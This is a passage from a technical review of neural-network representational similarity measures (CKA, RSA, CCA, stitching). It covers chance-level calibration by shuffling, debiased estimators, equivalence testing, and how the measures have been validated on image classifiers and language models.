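RSA stays near zero because a correlation subtracts the mean of each list of distances before comparing the lists. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, mean CCA falls again once the width d exceeds the number of inputs n. This would be expected if the mean includes all d directions, since n centered inputs can vary in at most n − 1 of them.

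Real layers are rarely isotropic, so their chance level is usually lower than their width suggests. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 20 would have an expected CKA of only about 0.02. A raw CKA near zero is unlikely unless the participation ratios are small compared with the number of inputs. When the ratios are large, unrelated networks get moderate scores, so an analyst who looks only for scores near zero will overlook these networks.

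### Calibrating a score by shuffling

The formula gives the average chance score but not how far chance scores spread around it, and most measures have no such formula. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the whole distribution by shuffling. Their procedure works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, compute the score again, and repeat this K times.
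3. Put the true score and the K shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of 201 values.
4. Rescale the true score to max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0), where s_max is the measure's highest possible value, usually one.

A perfect score stays at one, and every score at or below the threshold becomes zero. For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. Gröger and colleagues also report a p-value, which they calculate by counting the shuffled scores at least as high as the true one, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. They recommend at least 200 shuffles, because the calibrated scores of unrelated pairs vary noticeably with fewer than about 100.

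Shuffling preserves each network's own activations, including their participation ratio, and removes only the link between the two networks. If there was no link, the true pairing is equivalent to a random one, so its score has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of the activations.

This reasoning holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a sample contains ten frames from each of 100 videos, shuffling single frames breaks up these groups, which may make the null distribution too narrow. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or moving whole groups.

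To check the false positive rate, they generated pairs of independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths of 128 to 2,048, using both Gaussian and heavier-tailed noise. On most measures, raw scores rose as width increased relative to the number of inputs. The calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the procedure classified unrelated pairs as similar in no more than about 5 percent of cases.

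They tested power, the probability of detecting a link that exists, by adding the same signal to both matrices and varying its strength. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal grew. Signals that spanned five or ten directions remained detectable under more noise than signals in one direction. At the highest noise levels, raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores dropped to zero.

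Gröger and colleagues regard those zeros as correct because no detectable signal remains, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid overstating similarity. But both matrices still contained the shared signal by construction, so the zeros are false negatives for someone asking whether two networks have features in common.

### When the score is the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers. If the models are unrelated, on average about 29 of those pairs will still score above their own 5 percent thresholds. The highest score is therefore likely to look significant, and deeper models have more pairs that could produce a high score.

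Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the entire search on shuffled data. For each shuffle, they apply the same reordering to all layers of model B, recompute all the scores, and keep the highest. They then set the threshold from these maxima. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their chance scores rise and fall together. Reordering each layer separately would destroy that dependence and give the wrong distribution for the maximum.

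The test used simulated models with 2 to 128 layers of independent noise, each eight times as wide as the number of inputs. At that ratio, the expected CKA between any two of these layers is about 0.89. The maximum score across pairs rose with the number of layers, whether the scores were raw or calibrated one pair at a time. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the trend.

This method can miss real similarity between layers with low scores. Shi and colleagues find that the threshold for the maximum closely follows the highest chance level among the layer pairs, which belongs to the layers with the largest participation ratios. Suppose that two late layers have a CKA of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.05, while two early layers share nothing and have a chance level of 0.30. The highest raw score is then about 0.30, and the threshold for the maximum is about the same or slightly higher. The calibrated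 result will usually be zero, even though the late layers clearly share something.

The same effect can reverse the ranking of two model pairs, which matters for the dispute over vision and language models. An analyst can avoid it by choosing the layers in advance, or by using a measure whose chance level is the same for every pair of layers, such as mKNN.

### Corrections built into CKA

CKA also has a debiased version with a constant chance level. It leaves out the diagonal cells in each network's table of inner products, which compare each input with itself, and adjusts the centering accordingly. These cells are positive whatever the networks encode, so the diagonals match even when nothing else does. Shi and colleagues show that, regardless of the networks' widths, debiased CKA has a mean of exactly zero under shuffling and a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 with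 1,024 inputs. Individual scores can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with human brain recordings of responses to the same images. Ordinary CKA rose steadily from layer to layer, but it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the brain responses, so the rise by itself is not evidence that later layers resemble the brain more closely. The true pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one with fMRI, which measures blood flow, and the same as the shuffled one with MEG, which measures magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For the true pairings, it was slightly positive with fMRI and showed no alignment with MEG.

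In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, debiased CKA and shuffling gave nearly the same results. Debiasing takes less computation, but interpreting its score still requires a threshold, since a debiased score of 0.002 on 1,024 inputs is within the range expected by chance. Shuffling provides that threshold and also works for measures with no debiased version.

Both methods correct for having too few inputs, which raises CKA. Having too few neurons lowers it, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Their concern is brain recordings, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. If the full populations have participation ratios γ_A and γ_B, and a researcher records Q_A and Q_B neurons, debiased CKA is on average about

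true CKA / √((1 + (γ_A − 1)/Q_A) · (1 + (γ_B − 1)/Q_B))

Two identical populations with γ = 1,000 would score about 0.05 if the researcher recorded 50 neurons from each, and using more inputs would not raise the score. Chun and colleagues correct for this by also leaving out the terms in CKA's denominator that compare a neuron with itself. In a simulation where the true CKA was 1, their estimator recovered that value even from small samples of neurons.

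The superposed pair in the previous section also scored about 0.05, for the same reason. Chun and colleagues simulated neurons as random weighted sums of many uncorrelated inputs, and superposed neurons with random encodings have the same form. Chun and colleagues' correction should therefore raise the superposed pair's score to about 1.

That makes it a possible test for superposition, but only if the neurons of a layer behave like a random sample from a larger population. An artificial layer has no unrecorded neurons, so this is an assumption about how the layer arranges its features. The two-feature pair, (10a, b) and (a, 10b), violates this assumption. Its neurons don't correlate with each other, so removing the self-comparisons makes the denominator zero. Rotating the activations would change the denominator, so the corrected score, unlike ordinary CKA, depends on the neuron axes. Gröger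 and colleagues also found that the corrected score varied widely around zero for unrelated layers, so a single high value may not mean much.

None of these corrections gives an exactly unbiased estimate of CKA when the networks do share something. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no such estimate exists. They study a related distance, CKD, which subtracts one network's centered inner products from the other's and measures what remains. CKD is zero when the two geometries are identical, whereas CKA is zero when they are unrelated. Its square does have an unbiased estimate, and they prove that the variance of this estimate is at most

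C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/Q_A + 1/Q_B

The number of input dimensions does not affect this rate, so estimating similarity on natural images does not necessarily require vastly more data than on simple patterns. The bound also shows why adding inputs eventually stops helping if the number of recorded neurons stays small. Xiong and colleagues find a similar rate for the numerator of CKA, the part that should vanish when networks are unrelated. They did not try to minimize the constant C, so the bound describes how fast the error shrinks but does not give a usable margin of error for a particular score.

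### A calibrated zero is not evidence of difference

A calibrated score of zero means that the analyst could not distinguish the pair from unrelated networks using this measure and sample. This is strong evidence against shared features only if the test was likely to detect them.

The two-feature pair, for example, has a CKA of 0.02 with unlimited inputs. One neuron dominates each layer, so both participation ratios are about 1.02. After shuffling, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two dominant neurons. In unrelated data with n inputs, this exceeds about 3.84/n only 5 percent of the time. With 1,000 inputs, that threshold is about 0.004, so a score of 0.02 is well above it.

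With 100 inputs, the threshold is about 0.04. The pair passes only if a and b happen to correlate strongly enough in the sample to push the score above it, which occurs in roughly one sample in six. In the other five, the calibrated score is zero even though the networks share both features. At about 200 inputs the threshold drops below 0.02, and with more inputs than that the test rarely misses the similarity.

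Calibration does not make the score a better measure of how much the networks share. Even with 1,000 inputs, the calibrated value is only about 0.02, because calibration moves the zero point but does not correct for the unequal variances. Xiong and colleagues make the related criticism that empirical zero points do not remove the bias from a limited sample of inputs or neurons.

The superposed pair is detectable too. With 1,000 inputs, it would have a CKA of about 0.09, far outside the spread of the shuffled scores, while unrelated layers of the same kind would score about 0.045. A calibrated zero on a large sample is therefore some evidence against both explanations in the previous section, at least in their strong form, where the networks share all their features. The test could still miss weaker overlap, or a relationship that CKA cannot detect at all. For example, the two neurons in the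 first section identified the same four inputs but had a covariance of exactly zero. Repeating that experiment with more copies of its inputs would never produce a CKA above chance.

To claim that two networks differ, an analyst has to rule out any amount of sharing large enough to matter for her purpose. She first chooses the smallest such amount and works out what similarity score it would produce. She then computes a confidence interval for the true score and claims a difference only if the upper end is below that value. Statisticians call this equivalence testing because it shows that an effect is practically equivalent to zero.

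In the simplest case, each network has one neuron, and CKA is the squared correlation between the two. Suppose that a correlation of 0.1 or more in either direction, or a CKA of at least 0.01, would matter. The 95 percent margin for a one-sided test is about 1.645/√n. With 100 inputs, the margin is 0.16, so even an observed correlation of exactly zero could not rule out a true correlation of 0.1. With 1,000 inputs, the margin is 0.052, so an observed correlation between −0.048 and 0.048 would rule it out in both directions. Unrelated neurons give a correlation in that range about 87 percent of the time. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, would be nonsignificant for 95 percent of unrelated pairs at either sample size.

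A small score can correspond to a feature the network relies on, so the limit should be chosen carefully. In the earlier example based on the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, two networks that shared only their hard feature had a CKA of about 0.01. An analyst who set her limit at 0.05 would declare these networks different, even if the shared feature determined half of their outputs. She can find a suitable limit by adding a shared feature of known variance to two unrelated representations and measuring the score.

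Getting a reliable confidence interval for whole layers is harder. For CKD, Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the inputs and neurons to measure how much the estimate varies. They warn that it becomes unreliable when the true distance is near zero. The estimate of CKA's numerator has the same problem when the networks are unrelated, so the bootstrap is least reliable for near-zero CKA scores.

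A safer approach is to extend the planting experiment. The analyst shuffles the real activations to remove any existing link, plants a shared signal, and increases its strength until scores as low as the observed one appear in fewer than 5 percent of trials. That strength serves as an upper limit, because a stronger signal of that kind would probably have produced a higher score. The limit applies only to signals like the planted one, so she should try several, including some with low variance. Gröger and colleagues do not attempt to set such a limit, and they say that they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence, without proving it either way.

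### What other baselines test

Shuffling all the inputs tests whether the two networks' representations share any structure that distinguishes one input from another. This test is easy to pass, since two image networks might pass it just because both separate animals from vehicles. Shuffling only within each category keeps that similarity in the null distribution, so a score above the new threshold means that the networks also represent differences among animals or among vehicles in similar ways. If a pair passes the full shuffle but fails the restricted one, the analyst has evidence that both networks separate the categories, but not that they represent differences within a category similarly.

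Murphy and colleagues recommend random matrices as a second control. Replacing one network's activations with noise of the same shape shows what score can result from the size of the data alone. This control helps expose a biased measure, but it often sets the wrong threshold for comparing real networks. Noise usually has a higher participation ratio than real activations, so its chance level is also higher, and a small but genuine similarity could fall below that level.

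Noise is also too weak a baseline for linear regression, but for a different reason. Almost any function of an image predicts something about another network's responses to it, even on new images, where random numbers predict nothing. A stricter control replaces the learned features with the same number of random features computed from the image, for example by passing it through random weights. If the learned features predict the other network no better than these do, the regression score is no evidence that the two networks learned the same things.

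Comparing untrained networks gives a baseline for the whole architecture by measuring how much similarity exists before any learning. This similarity can be considerable. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) attributes it to the inputs. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in both random networks, so the two tables of inner products resemble each other even though the networks behave quite differently.

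Shuffling does not remove this kind of similarity, because the networks' responses to the same inputs really do correspond. Gröger and colleagues did find that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise. Natural images have much more structure for both networks' responses to reflect, so the result may not hold for them.

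*Deconfounded Representation Similarity* adjusts the similarities between each network's representations for the similarities between the inputs themselves. After this adjustment, two random ResNets scored much lower than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, as one would hope. But the adjustment can also remove shared features that correlate with pixel similarity, such as overall brightness. Networks with a low adjusted score may therefore still share such features.

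A trained pair can also score lower than an untrained pair, probably because training has moved at least one network's geometry away from that of the inputs. The two trained networks may still have learned the same features but given them different variances, so the lower score alone is not enough to conclude that they learned different things.

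## Trained networks that behave alike but score low

Networks with identical outputs can still have a low similarity score, as in the rescaled ReLU example. Researchers have studied how much the scores can vary when behaviour is similar, both by changing a network's activations while holding its behaviour fixed and by comparing many ordinary networks that perform the same task. CKA can fall substantially with almost no loss of accuracy, but a low score is not necessarily wrong just because the networks behave alike.

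### Lowering CKA on purpose

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues used stitching to compare image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The stitching map was a single affine layer. With ResNet-20, stitching at most layers produced a network nearly as accurate as the original. When stitched at the worst layer, the network still reached 80 percent of the original accuracy.

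To test whether good stitching requires a high CKA, they then stitched a trained network to itself. The stitching map started as the identity, so the activations before and after it were the same and their CKA was 1. They trained the map to lower that CKA while keeping the network's classifications correct. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

A score of 0.7 is low for this setting, since stitched pairs of separately trained ResNets averaged 0.92. The later layers were frozen, which limited how much the map could change before accuracy fell. The experiment therefore shows only that CKA can drop by about 0.3 without affecting behaviour, not that it can fall to near zero.

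A year later, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how to get closer to zero. Their theorem compares two copies of the same activations. In one copy, a group of inputs moves some distance in a single direction while the rest stay in place. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the copies approaches

m/(1 − m) · ‖μ‖²/V · √PR

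Here m is the share of inputs that move, μ is the mean of their original activations, and V is the mean squared length of all the original activations, after centering. PR is the participation ratio from the previous section.

After a large enough move, nearly all the variance in the second copy lies along one direction, which encodes only whether an input belongs to the moved group. CKA then depends on how much of the original variance is explained by membership in that group. Suppose one of ten equally common classes moves, ‖μ‖² is a tenth of V, and PR is 25. As the move grows, CKA approaches (1/9) × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.06. Moving a class does not always bring the score close to zero, however. If each class had instead collapsed to a single point, with all ten points equally far apart, the limit would be 1/3.

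Moving one input out of 10,000 can lower CKA even more. If that input's original activation has typical length and PR is again 25, CKA approaches about 0.0005 as the input moves farther. But the input would have to move about 100 times the typical length to contribute as much variance as all the others combined. Davari and colleagues also found that moving a single input lowered CKA only at relatively large distances.

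None of this has to affect the output. If the next layer's weight vectors are all perpendicular to the direction of the move, that layer computes exactly what it did before.

Davari and colleagues tested the effect on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and fitted a linear classifier to them. Then they moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and edited activations quickly dropped to about zero, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90 percent of both sets correctly.

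In that test they edited recorded activations without changing the network. In another, they retrained the network to reproduce its earlier outputs while also matching a target table of CKA scores between its own layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9 percent to 85.4 percent when they pushed all the scores down, and to 85.5 percent when they pushed them all up. They could even make the table look like a Christmas tree or a goblin with a similar loss of accuracy. When they raised the scores, the network shifted part of one class away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the training objective didn't specify this method.

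These scores compare layers of one network, so the retraining experiment did not produce two networks with the same behaviour and a CKA near zero. Davari and colleagues accept that some of the changes they studied may never arise in many applications, but they cite ordinary large networks in which a few dominant inputs caused high CKA between later layers. An analyst can check for such inputs by plotting the activations along their main directions of variance, then recomputing the score without the outliers.

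In both papers, the researchers set out to change the score. Later work compared networks that nobody had altered for this purpose and studied when a low score reflects a real difference between them.

### Low scores between ordinary networks

Almudévar and Ortega base their comparison on usable information, which depends on who is reading the representation. For a family V of permitted predictors, the usable information that a representation Z carries about a label Y is

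I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers) that any predictor in the family can reach with Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without Z. For example, two independent binary neurons determine their XOR, but a linear predictor can extract no usable information about the XOR from them.

They prove that stitching estimates a quantity of this kind. Suppose an analyst feeds A's activations through the best permitted map into B's later layers. Any increase in loss, compared with using B's own activations, measures the information about the label that B offers beyond what A can supply through such maps. It does not measure what A has and B lacks, so stitching B into A can give a different result. For example, stitching one layer of a network forward to the next always works if the permitted maps are flexible enough, because the network's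 own transformation between them is a suitable map, but stitching backward can fail if that transformation discarded information.

Their experiments covered 58 trained models with 14 architectures on six image datasets, giving 12,459 pairs of layers. Each pair came from either two fully connected networks or two convolutional ones. For each pair, they trained maps in both directions from three families: approximate rotations, approximate rotations with uniform rescaling, and unrestricted affine maps. The functional score was the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's original accuracy, in the worse of the two directions. The representational score was their measure of explained variance from the first section.

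Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. As the representational score approached one, so did the chance of a functional score above 0.95. But functional scores above 0.95 were also frequent among pairs with low representational scores, although Almudévar and Ortega show this in plots and do not give an overall rate.

The same pattern probably applies to CKA and RSA. In the fully connected networks, both measures closely followed the representational score for rotations with rescaling (R² = 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for RSA). SVCCA followed it less closely (R² = 0.650).

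Functional similarity also depends on the difficulty of the task. CIFAR-100 sorts images into 100 classes, which form 20 broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega used the same representations for both tasks and found higher functional similarity for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes. A network can lose the distinction between two kinds of flower and still recognize flowers. For the most demanding task, reconstructing the whole input, the functional and representational definitions of similarity coincide.

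These results make a low score weaker evidence that two networks use different task-relevant features, at least for image classifiers trained on labels. The study included no transformers or language models. The low scores could still be accurate, because two networks could share everything the task requires and differ in everything else.

### When networks with the same output really differ

Suppose a task requires only a feature r. Network A has two neurons with activations (r, 3p), and network B has two with activations (r, 3q), where r, p and q are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Both networks read out the first neuron and ignore the second, so their outputs are identical. Their CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01, and R² is 0.1 in both directions. The low scores are correct, because the networks do encode different things: no map can recover p from B or q from A. The scores would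 mislead only someone who wanted to know whether the networks share r.

The table compares this pair with two from earlier sections. In the first row, the task is to output both a and b.

| Pair | Linear CKA | R² (worse direction) | Linear stitching in both directions | What the networks share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed variances: (10a, b) and (a, 10b) | 0.02 | 1 | succeeds | both features |
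| Different irrelevant features: (r, 3p) and (r, 3q) | 0.01 | 0.1 | succeeds | the task feature only |
| XOR computed in two ways | 0.2 | 0.33 | succeeds | XOR only |

Stitching succeeds in all three cases because the stitching map only has to supply what the receiving network uses to compute its output. In the XOR example, a linear map can compute the answer from the first network's neurons and send it to one neuron of the second, leaving the other at zero. The second network then gives the right output, even though neither of its neurons has its usual activation. R² separates the first pair from the other two.

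In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much freedom of this kind two-layer linear networks have. These networks compute W₂W₁x from an input x, and their hidden activations are W₁x. For a given training set, they derived every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest possible error. Some of these solutions transform the task-relevant information by different linear maps, as in the pair with reversed variances. Others also carry irrelevant information about the input, which the second layer ignores or cancels, as in the pair with p and q.

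The freedom is large enough that they could choose weights that made the hidden activations, plotted as points, outline an elephant without changing the network's function. They also took a nonlinear ReLU network that had 1,024 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits, and rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image.

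Braun and colleagues also changed the weights at random while keeping the network's function the same. RSA scores between the least constrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably. Linear regression scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. They were lowest when a network that kept only task-relevant information was used to predict one that also kept irrelevant information. These low scores are accurate, because the first network lacks information that the second encodes.

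Whether training leads to such solutions depends on what else it favours. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noise in the weights determines the hidden geometry, but neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs does. Large hidden activations amplify noise in the second layer's weights, but small activations require large second-layer weights, which amplify noise in the first layer's weights. Up to constants set by the noise levels, the most robust solution minimizes the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared second-layer weights.

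Suppose the two terms count equally. In the pair with reversed variances, a network with hidden activations (10a, b) needs second-layer weights of 1/10 and 1 to output a and b, so its penalty is 100 + 1 + 0.01 + 1 = 102.01. A network with activations (a, b) and weights of 1 has a penalty of 4. Both networks in the pair could lower their penalty by moving toward (a, b), and their CKA would be 1 if they both reached it. In the pair with irrelevant features, dropping p or q would reduce the penalty from 11 to 2.

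A low score is therefore stronger evidence of a difference that matters when both networks trained under the same pressure toward small activations and weights, because this pressure tends to remove harmless differences. The exact theory covers only two-layer linear networks, but the digit classifiers behaved consistently with it. Adding unused neurons or rescaling existing ones left the output unchanged but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Different pressures can still lead to different geometries, and minimizing the weights of both layers, for instance, generally gives another fixed arrangement of the inputs.

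Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked how closely two models' outputs must match to guarantee that their representations match. They studied models that give each label y a vector g(y) and each input x an activation vector f(x), and assign each label a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers and language models have this form, with f(x) as the activations of the last hidden layer. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map converts one model's activations into the other's.

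This guarantee requires more labels than dimensions. A language model can meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and only on the order of thousands of dimensions. A ten-class classifier with hundreds of neurons in its last hidden layer cannot meet it. Even when the guarantee holds, CKA can be low, as it is for the pair with reversed variances.

The guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues start with a model whose label vectors all have length ρ, and in which each input's activation is closest in direction to the vector of the label the model predicts. They build a second model by rearranging the label vectors and moving each activation along with its label. Cats might then lie next to dogs in one model and next to trucks in the other. At moderate ρ, the models disagree about which wrong label is most plausible.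 As ρ grows, both give nearly all the probability to the same label, and the average KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero. The activations don't change as ρ grows, and for some rearrangements no linear map relates one model's activations to the other's.

Both models still encode which class an image belongs to, but they place different classes close together. Nielsen and colleagues found an apparently similar effect in CIFAR-10 classifiers, some of which performed about equally well but had dissimilar representations. They also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, and prove that a small distance implies similar representations. Agreement on the log-probabilities of unlikely labels is therefore better evidence of similar representations than agreement on accuracy.

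### Why a successful stitch can mislead

Because stitching tests function directly, it may seem a good way to decide whether a low similarity score is misleading. At the last hidden layer, however, an unrestricted linear stitch between two classifiers can succeed whatever the receiving network encodes. Let W_A and W_B be the weights from the last hidden layer to the class scores, and let a be A's activations. If B has at least as many neurons in this layer as there are classes, and the rows of W_B are linearly independent, its pseudoinverse W_B⁺ satisfies W_B·W_B⁺ = I. An analyst can then use the map W_B⁺W_A, which gives

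W_B(W_B⁺W_A a) = W_A a

The stitched network has A's output, apart from constant terms that an affine map can correct. B's activations do not affect the result. Two classifiers with equal accuracy will therefore pass the stitching test in both directions, even if they share only the labels.

At earlier layers, a linear map has less power because B's remaining layers are nonlinear. A flexible enough map could still compute the label from A's activations and output an activation that B assigns to that label, so almost any two informative representations would match. This may account for some of the high functional scores that Almudévar and Ortega found with affine maps trained on classification loss. It is less likely to explain the scores they found with approximate rotations, since a rotation cannot discard most of A's activations and rebuild B's.

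The same problem arises when networks use different cues. Suppose each digit class in a training set has its own colour, and network A recognizes digits by shape while network B uses colour. A map can turn A's signal for the shape of a 3 into B's signal for the colour of a 3, so the stitched network will classify the training images correctly even though A encodes no colour. Testing on images with mismatched colours would reveal the difference, because B would classify them by colour and the stitched network would classify them by shape.

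Part of the problem is how researchers train the map. They can train it to give correct labels, to reproduce B's outputs, or to reproduce B's activations at the stitched layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) tests these choices and reports that maps trained on the task loss produce activations far from those the receiving layers normally handle, even between layers with identical architecture. Such maps can also make a layer appear more similar to a different layer than to itself. Maps trained to reproduce activations avoided these problems where a match was possible, but it is unclear how widely the problems occur.

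However, matching activations directly can be too strict, because it counts errors in directions that don't affect the later layers. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, maps fitted by least squares did well at many layers but made accuracy collapse at several others, where maps trained on the task loss succeeded. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise, requiring the map to reproduce the activations of B's later layers, up to the one before the output. This would not help in the XOR example if the output came immediately after the stitched layer, because there would be no later hidden layer to match.

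*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using an untrained network as a control here too, by stitching from it to estimate how much the stitching map itself learns. It also derives an upper bound on stitching error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Such a bound can guarantee good stitching when alignment is high, but a low score does not imply that stitching will fail.

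A failed stitch can also have more than one explanation. Training may find a poor map, which is why Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares solution and treated stitched accuracy as a lower bound. The map may also be too simple, for example if the networks hold the same features in superposition. A positive control can help rule out both.

### Carrying interventions from one network to another

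Researchers can also change the activations in one network, translate the change into the other, and compare the effects on their outputs. If the networks use a shared feature in the same way, changing it should affect their outputs similarly. This is a stricter test than checking whether their answers match, because it measures how the outputs respond to changes in specific internal information.

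*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a preprint from October 2026, reports such a test on Pythia, a family of language models that share a tokenizer. The test covers four configurations, each linking a layer of a smaller model to a layer of a larger one, with models of about 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. For each configuration, the researchers fitted a linear map on half of 240 text sequences and tested it on the other half. They perturbed the smaller model's activations at one position, used the map to carry the perturbation into the larger model, and correlated the resulting shifts in the two models' next-word predictions. They did this 480 times per configuration, measuring each perturbation's effect over 16 sequences.

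They ran the same test on maps and models that should fail. The table gives medians across the four configurations.

| Map | R² on held-out text | CKA | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to matching activations | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| The same map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
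| Fitted to an untrained target model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The genuine map passed the test in all four configurations, with a correlation above the threshold of 0.2, and none of the controls passed in any configuration. CKA could not distinguish the genuine map from a rotated one, because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map. The map fitted on disjoint text predicted activations fairly well but did not transfer the effects, so a high R² does not show that a map transfers them.

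The preprint repeats the test on three pairs of ESM-2 models, which are trained on protein sequences. The genuine maps explained a median of only 47 percent of the variance in the target's activations, yet the median correlation between effects was close to 1. Two models can therefore respond almost identically to the tested changes even when a linear map leaves about half the variance in one model's activations unexplained.

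The evidence on near-zero scores is indirect. The genuine Pythia pairs had a median CKA of 0.61, although one scored no higher than 0.5. The only median near zero came from the untrained target, which had no learned features to share. The results also come from a single recent preprint that tested a few small models and compared them only within one family. The researchers strengthened their controls after an early version proved too easy to reject. Comparing next-word predictions requires a shared vocabulary, so the method would need another way to compare outputs for models with different tokenizers or kinds of input.

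An analyst could apply the method to a near-zero score by fitting a map between the two networks on some inputs and transferring interventions in both directions on others. She should fit the map to activations, because fitting it to the task loss could produce a map like W_B⁺W_A, which carries over changes in the output even if the networks share no features. If the effects matched much better than with shuffled or rotated maps, the networks would share information that both use, despite the low score. The result would apply only to the kinds of change she tested. Differences between ordinary activations consist mostly of high-variance features, so she would need separate interventions to test a weak feature such as the parity signal in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

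## How similarity measures are themselves tested

The true similarity of two trained networks is unknown, so researchers test similarity measures on cases where they know part of the answer in advance. For example, they may have good reason to think that one pair of layers is more alike than another, or they may have damaged a representation themselves. These tests can show that a measure ranks pairs in the wrong order, but they can show what a score of 0.03 means only if they include pairs that share very little.

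### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing similarity measures on pairs of networks with the same architecture, trained from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the measure should give its highest score to the layer at the same depth in the other. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure scored the matching layer highest. They then repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four points in each of the 12 sublayers.

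| Measure | Correct layer, convolutional networks (%) | Correct sublayer, Transformers (%, range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |

The convolutional networks had nine layers, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. Three of the CCA-based measures did no better than that. Mean CCA did much worse, so it consistently gave wrong layers higher scores. This is probably because the layers of a convolutional network differ greatly in width (their number of neurons). The chance level of CCA depends on width, so some layers may score highly against everything. The Transformer sublayers all have the same width, and every measure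 passed the test on them. Mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The result that made CKA popular therefore supports using it for convolutional networks, but doesn't show that it is the better measure in general.

The test also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the scores. A measure that gave 0.03 to every matching pair of layers and 0.01 to every other pair would have an accuracy of 100 percent.

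### Did the older measures miss shared features?

Before CKA, several researchers had concluded that networks trained from different seeds have little in common in their intermediate layers. Kornblith and colleagues cite the original SVCCA work and a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues. They describe the 2018 study as a search for the largest group of neurons in each network such that every neuron in one group is, within some tolerance, a linear combination of the neurons in the other. For intermediate layers, these groups were very small. Once CKA reliably identified corresponding layers, the earlier results looked like failures of the measures.

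An example shows why both results can be right. Suppose two layers have 64 neurons each. Ten directions, identical in both networks, carry 90 percent of the variance in equal shares. The other 54 directions carry the remaining 10 percent and are unrelated between the networks. Each neuron is an even mixture of all 64 directions. The measures then give very different scores:

- Linear CKA is 0.998, because squaring the variances makes the 54 weak directions negligible.
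- Linear regression R² is 0.90.
- The mean squared CCA correlation is 10/64, or about 0.16, because all directions count equally.
- The largest matching groups of neurons are empty if the tolerance allows less than 10 percent of a neuron's variance to go unexplained.

Real networks may be close to this. Kornblith and colleagues compared two of their networks one principal direction at a time. The networks agreed on the directions with the most variance, but there were far fewer of these than the layer had dimensions. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, they agreed on about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

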